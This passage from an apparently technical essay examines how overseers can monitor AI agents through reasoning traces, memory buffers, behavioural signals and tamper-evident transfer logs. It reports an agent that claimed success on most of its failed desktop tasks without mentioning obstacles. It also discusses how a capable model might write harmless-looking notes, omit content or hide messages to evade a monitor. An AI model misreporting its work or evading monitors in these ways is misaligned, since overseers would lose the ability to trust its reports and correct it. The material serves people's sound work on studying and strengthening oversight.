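The case for reading a model's buffer resembles the case for monitoring its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the reasoning trace as a form of working memory. On hard enough tasks, a standard model has to write out intermediate results to finish, and people can usually understand them because the model learned from human text. On easier tasks, the model may not need to write out its reasoning, even if it tends to. Monitoring can still catch misconduct on those tasks, but a trace that shows no misconduct is weaker evidence that there was none.

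Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. More training on final answers alone could make that reasoning drift from ordinary language. Training a model to make its reasoning look acceptable could teach it to leave out the parts a monitor needs. New designs could also let models reason at length without writing it down.

Early measurements were encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed tests of legibility and coverage that take few resources to run. Legibility is roughly whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is roughly whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the answer. Both tests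 would be useful for a buffer because 20 clear entries can still omit the fact on which an agent based a purchase.

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, it reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "substantial decrease" from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

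Nobody outside OpenAI has established the cause. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper design may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as the company's previous models.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They tracked how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning text looks like. Better base models and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could improve the second. Together, the two measures support this expectation,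 but only indirectly.

This trend affects the reasoning recorded in a buffer more than the facts. A model that can compare offers without writing anything down may leave no record of why it prefers supplier 7, but it still needs a source for the price.

### What the notes leave out

The agent decides what to write to the buffer, and a monitor can detect an omission only by checking for specific content. For example, it can check for rules missing after a summary, which were a strong warning sign of violations in Chen's tests.

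A false entry can mislead the monitor as well as the agent. A careful reader of the supplier agent's notes would see a price of $4.10, see the agent choose the cheapest offer and find nothing wrong, even if the page listed $4.70.

The agent may also act on something outside the buffer. In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments, actions followed the model's current reasoning even when that reasoning conflicted with recorded facts. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes, and a developer could do the same with stored notes. If the developer raises supplier 7's price in a copy of the buffer and the agent still chooses supplier 7, the price probably didn't determine its choice.

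A capable model might also write harmless-looking notes on purpose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that models could in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text, where no monitor could detect them. But in the stress tests they cite, models struggled to evade a monitor while doing tasks that required written reasoning.

A small buffer might make hidden messages more likely. Sheffield and colleagues mention a theoretical argument that a narrow channel encourages a model to put more information into each token, though they are unsure how much weight it deserves. MemAgent's short notes are modest evidence against this argument, since they stayed readable even though training rewarded only correct answers.

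### Memories stored as numbers

In November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues wrote that agent memory currently takes the form of text, but that developers might in future build banks of stored activations. They consider such banks somewhat less worrying than a model that feeds its internal state back into itself at every token, because the loop runs more slowly, but they still count them as adding to opaque depth.

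Some research systems already store numbers. KVMEM, described earlier, stores and reloads the values a model computed for a text. If each value returns to the layer that produced it, as in an ordinary key-value cache, information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the store adds little depth even though nobody can read it. A monitor could read the original text if the harness kept it, but it would also need a record of which parts the system had reloaded.

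Test-time training stores information in the model's weights by updating them as the model works through a task. Some versions train the updates themselves to carry useful information forward. Sheffield and colleagues count these as opaque memory too, though they say reasonable definitions could treat simpler versions differently.

Unreadable state can also persist by accident. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open models in which the harness cancelled part of a conversation but the server kept the cached values from it. The cancelled text was absent from the next request, yet the cached values changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The equation given above does not hold in such cases, and a monitor reading the complete prompt could not have explained the decision. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

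Sometimes the obstacle is only access, as with the encrypted items that OpenAI's compaction returns.

### Watching what the agent does

A monitor can avoid some of these problems by watching the agent's behaviour instead of relying only on the agent's own report. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on the model qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and changing system settings. It failed 71 tasks, but ended 64 of those runs by claiming success. In 61 of the 64, it mentioned no obstacle. The agent had a command for reporting failure, but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

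The runs themselves contained better signs of trouble. Kumar and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning for phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles". These appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs averaged 25.6 such phrases, and successful runs averaged 3.5. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, which explains part of the difference.

CURA, their monitor, combines six signals at each step. They include the rate of such phrases, the number of tokens the agent writes, how unusual the timing and screen changes are, and whether the agent keeps returning to the same screens. It adds them into a score *S*ₜ, which is higher when the step looks less like those in successful runs, and keeps a running total:

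$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

A single odd step with a score of 1.5 raises the total by 1, and two ordinary steps with a score of 0 bring it back down. A series of odd steps keeps raising the total until it reaches a threshold and triggers an alarm. The monitor makes no extra calls to a language model.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs. The method gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate on similar runs stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, CURA caught 42.3% of failures and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. At those rates, it would raise about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones across all 361 runs. For the failures it caught, the median warning came 31 steps before the run ended.

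Much of this information is in the length of the run. After a run had finished, CURA was not significantly better than a token count at telling failures from successes. But while runs were in progress, CURA caught 41% of failures against 34% for the token count at the same 10% limit, and 56% against 38% at a 20% limit. When Kumar and colleagues used the alarms to decide which tasks to hand to a stronger planning model, the number of tasks fully solved rose from 290 to 305.

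CURA still missed more than half of the failures at the 10% limit. It does badly when an agent fails quickly and quietly, and it can't detect a mistaken belief that doesn't disturb the agent's behaviour. For example, the supplier agent with the wrong price of $4.10 would work as smoothly as one with the right price, though comparing the stored entry with the page would expose the error. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and Kumar and colleagues did not test agents that try to avoid detection.

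In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failure in 2,183 runs by five models on two sets of web tasks. Because a failed run often begins well, they used a language model to mark the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and the monitor had to predict whether the run had passed that point. In a check on 150 runs, 80% of these marks were within one step of a human's choice.

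One version of the monitor used 31 simple measures of what had happened so far, such as repeated actions, loops and errors. Another prompted the agent several times for its intention, its next action and the result it expected, then measured how much the answers varied. On the AUROC scale used earlier, where guessing scores 0.5, the simple measures scored 0.68 to 0.85 across the ten combinations of model and task set. The agent's stated confidence scored lower in all ten, from 0.54 to 0.69.

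Pan and colleagues also compared the combination of both versions against existing methods, some of which need access to the model's internal probabilities. They made 15 comparisons on each task set, using three measures for each of the five models. Their signals matched or beat the best existing method in all 15 on one task set and in 9 on the other. The repeated questions helped consistently only on the set that used live websites, and they required extra model calls.

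Neither study gave its monitor a memory buffer to read, so they don't show how much a buffer would add. Both studies also used text the agent wrote as it worked, so they don't test monitoring based on actions alone.

### Recording each change to the memory

A monitor that sees only the current buffer can't tell where an entry came from or what it replaced. Researchers have studied this problem less than storage and search. In their survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it or recovering from errors.

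Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for every transfer of information into, out of or within an agent's memory. For a write, the harness logs the time, the writer, the source and how far to trust it. It also logs a hash of the content, a short code that changes if the content does. For a compaction, it logs which names, numbers and rules were present before and after, and where to find the full history. Each record also contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone later alters a record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record.

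The harness has to create these records itself and keep them where the agent can't edit them. If it relied on text inside a web page to identify the source, an attacker could write a false source into the page.

Shah and Kathrotia tested the scheme on 240 simulated runs. Half were normal, and the others contained planted faults of six kinds, including rules lost in compaction, reused approvals, and cached values left behind after a cancelled step. They compared their records with two ordinary kinds of log:

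| Record | Faults detected | False alarms on normal runs | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard activity log | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks compare hashes, names and approvals without calling a model. They missed ten of the 120 faults, all of them rules that disappeared when a summary reworded the text. Adding model checks caught eight of those ten. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between each entry and its source, the share of faulty steps they could identify fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. When they instead removed the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text, the share fell to 83.3%.

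These figures probably overstate how well the records would work in practice, because the same researchers designed both the records and the faults. But the records are small, averaging 524 bytes, and the fixed checks typically take less than a tenth of a millisecond. For the supplier agent, 20 tool results and 20 writes would produce about 21 kilobytes of records, plus the saved pages. Someone checking the price of $4.10 could then go straight to the page it came from. The log alone would not show that the price was wrong, and Shah and Kathrotia call it an open problem to check whether an entry is true when no test can settle the question.

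### Checking that the memory works

A memory system can also break without anyone noticing. If its search stops working, the agent may simply receive fewer notes. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a coding agent that had worked on one project since January 2026, carrying facts, decisions and lessons between sessions. The project had grown to about 633,000 lines of code.

From July, a program ran 11 checks at the start of every session. Among other things, they tested whether the index was up to date, the memory files were intact, search was working and the notes shown at the start had changed since the last session. The program suggested a fix for each failed check. The checks used fixed rules, so the agent's model did not judge its own memory.

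The small programs that saved and fetched memories also logged every run before starting work. If one crashed, the log showed a failure, and if one stopped running, the next session's checks detected the gap. In two months, the log recorded 78,933 runs and 85 failures, 84 of them in the first three weeks. The causes were ordinary software faults, such as text in the wrong encoding and two programs trying to use the database at once, and most stopped after specific fixes. A crash before the log entry, or a fault in the log itself, could still have gone unrecorded.

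During a ten-day period with more detailed records, Helwig judged every failed check to be a real problem, such as an out-of-date index or a search server that wasn't ready. Timing records from the same period showed a delay of 11.3 seconds in a program that was supposed to finish within three. The system's 580 automated tests had missed it because they all ran offline. Other logs showed that a backup search model could never have worked, because it produced lists of 768 numbers for an index that required 1,024. Helwig then added a check for that mismatch.

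This is one project, reported by the person who built the system with help from the agent that used it. There was no comparison period without the checks, so the report shows what they detected but not whether they improved the agent's work. The checks also tested whether the memory system was working, not whether its notes were true. The system had automatically saved 340 decisions and abandoned approaches, and a separate review kept only 106 of them.

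An agent can also fail to act on the right note even when the memory works and puts that note in its context. Early in the project, before the checks existed, the agent proposed building the same component in three sessions in a row, even though the component already existed and the documents describing it were in the agent's context each time.
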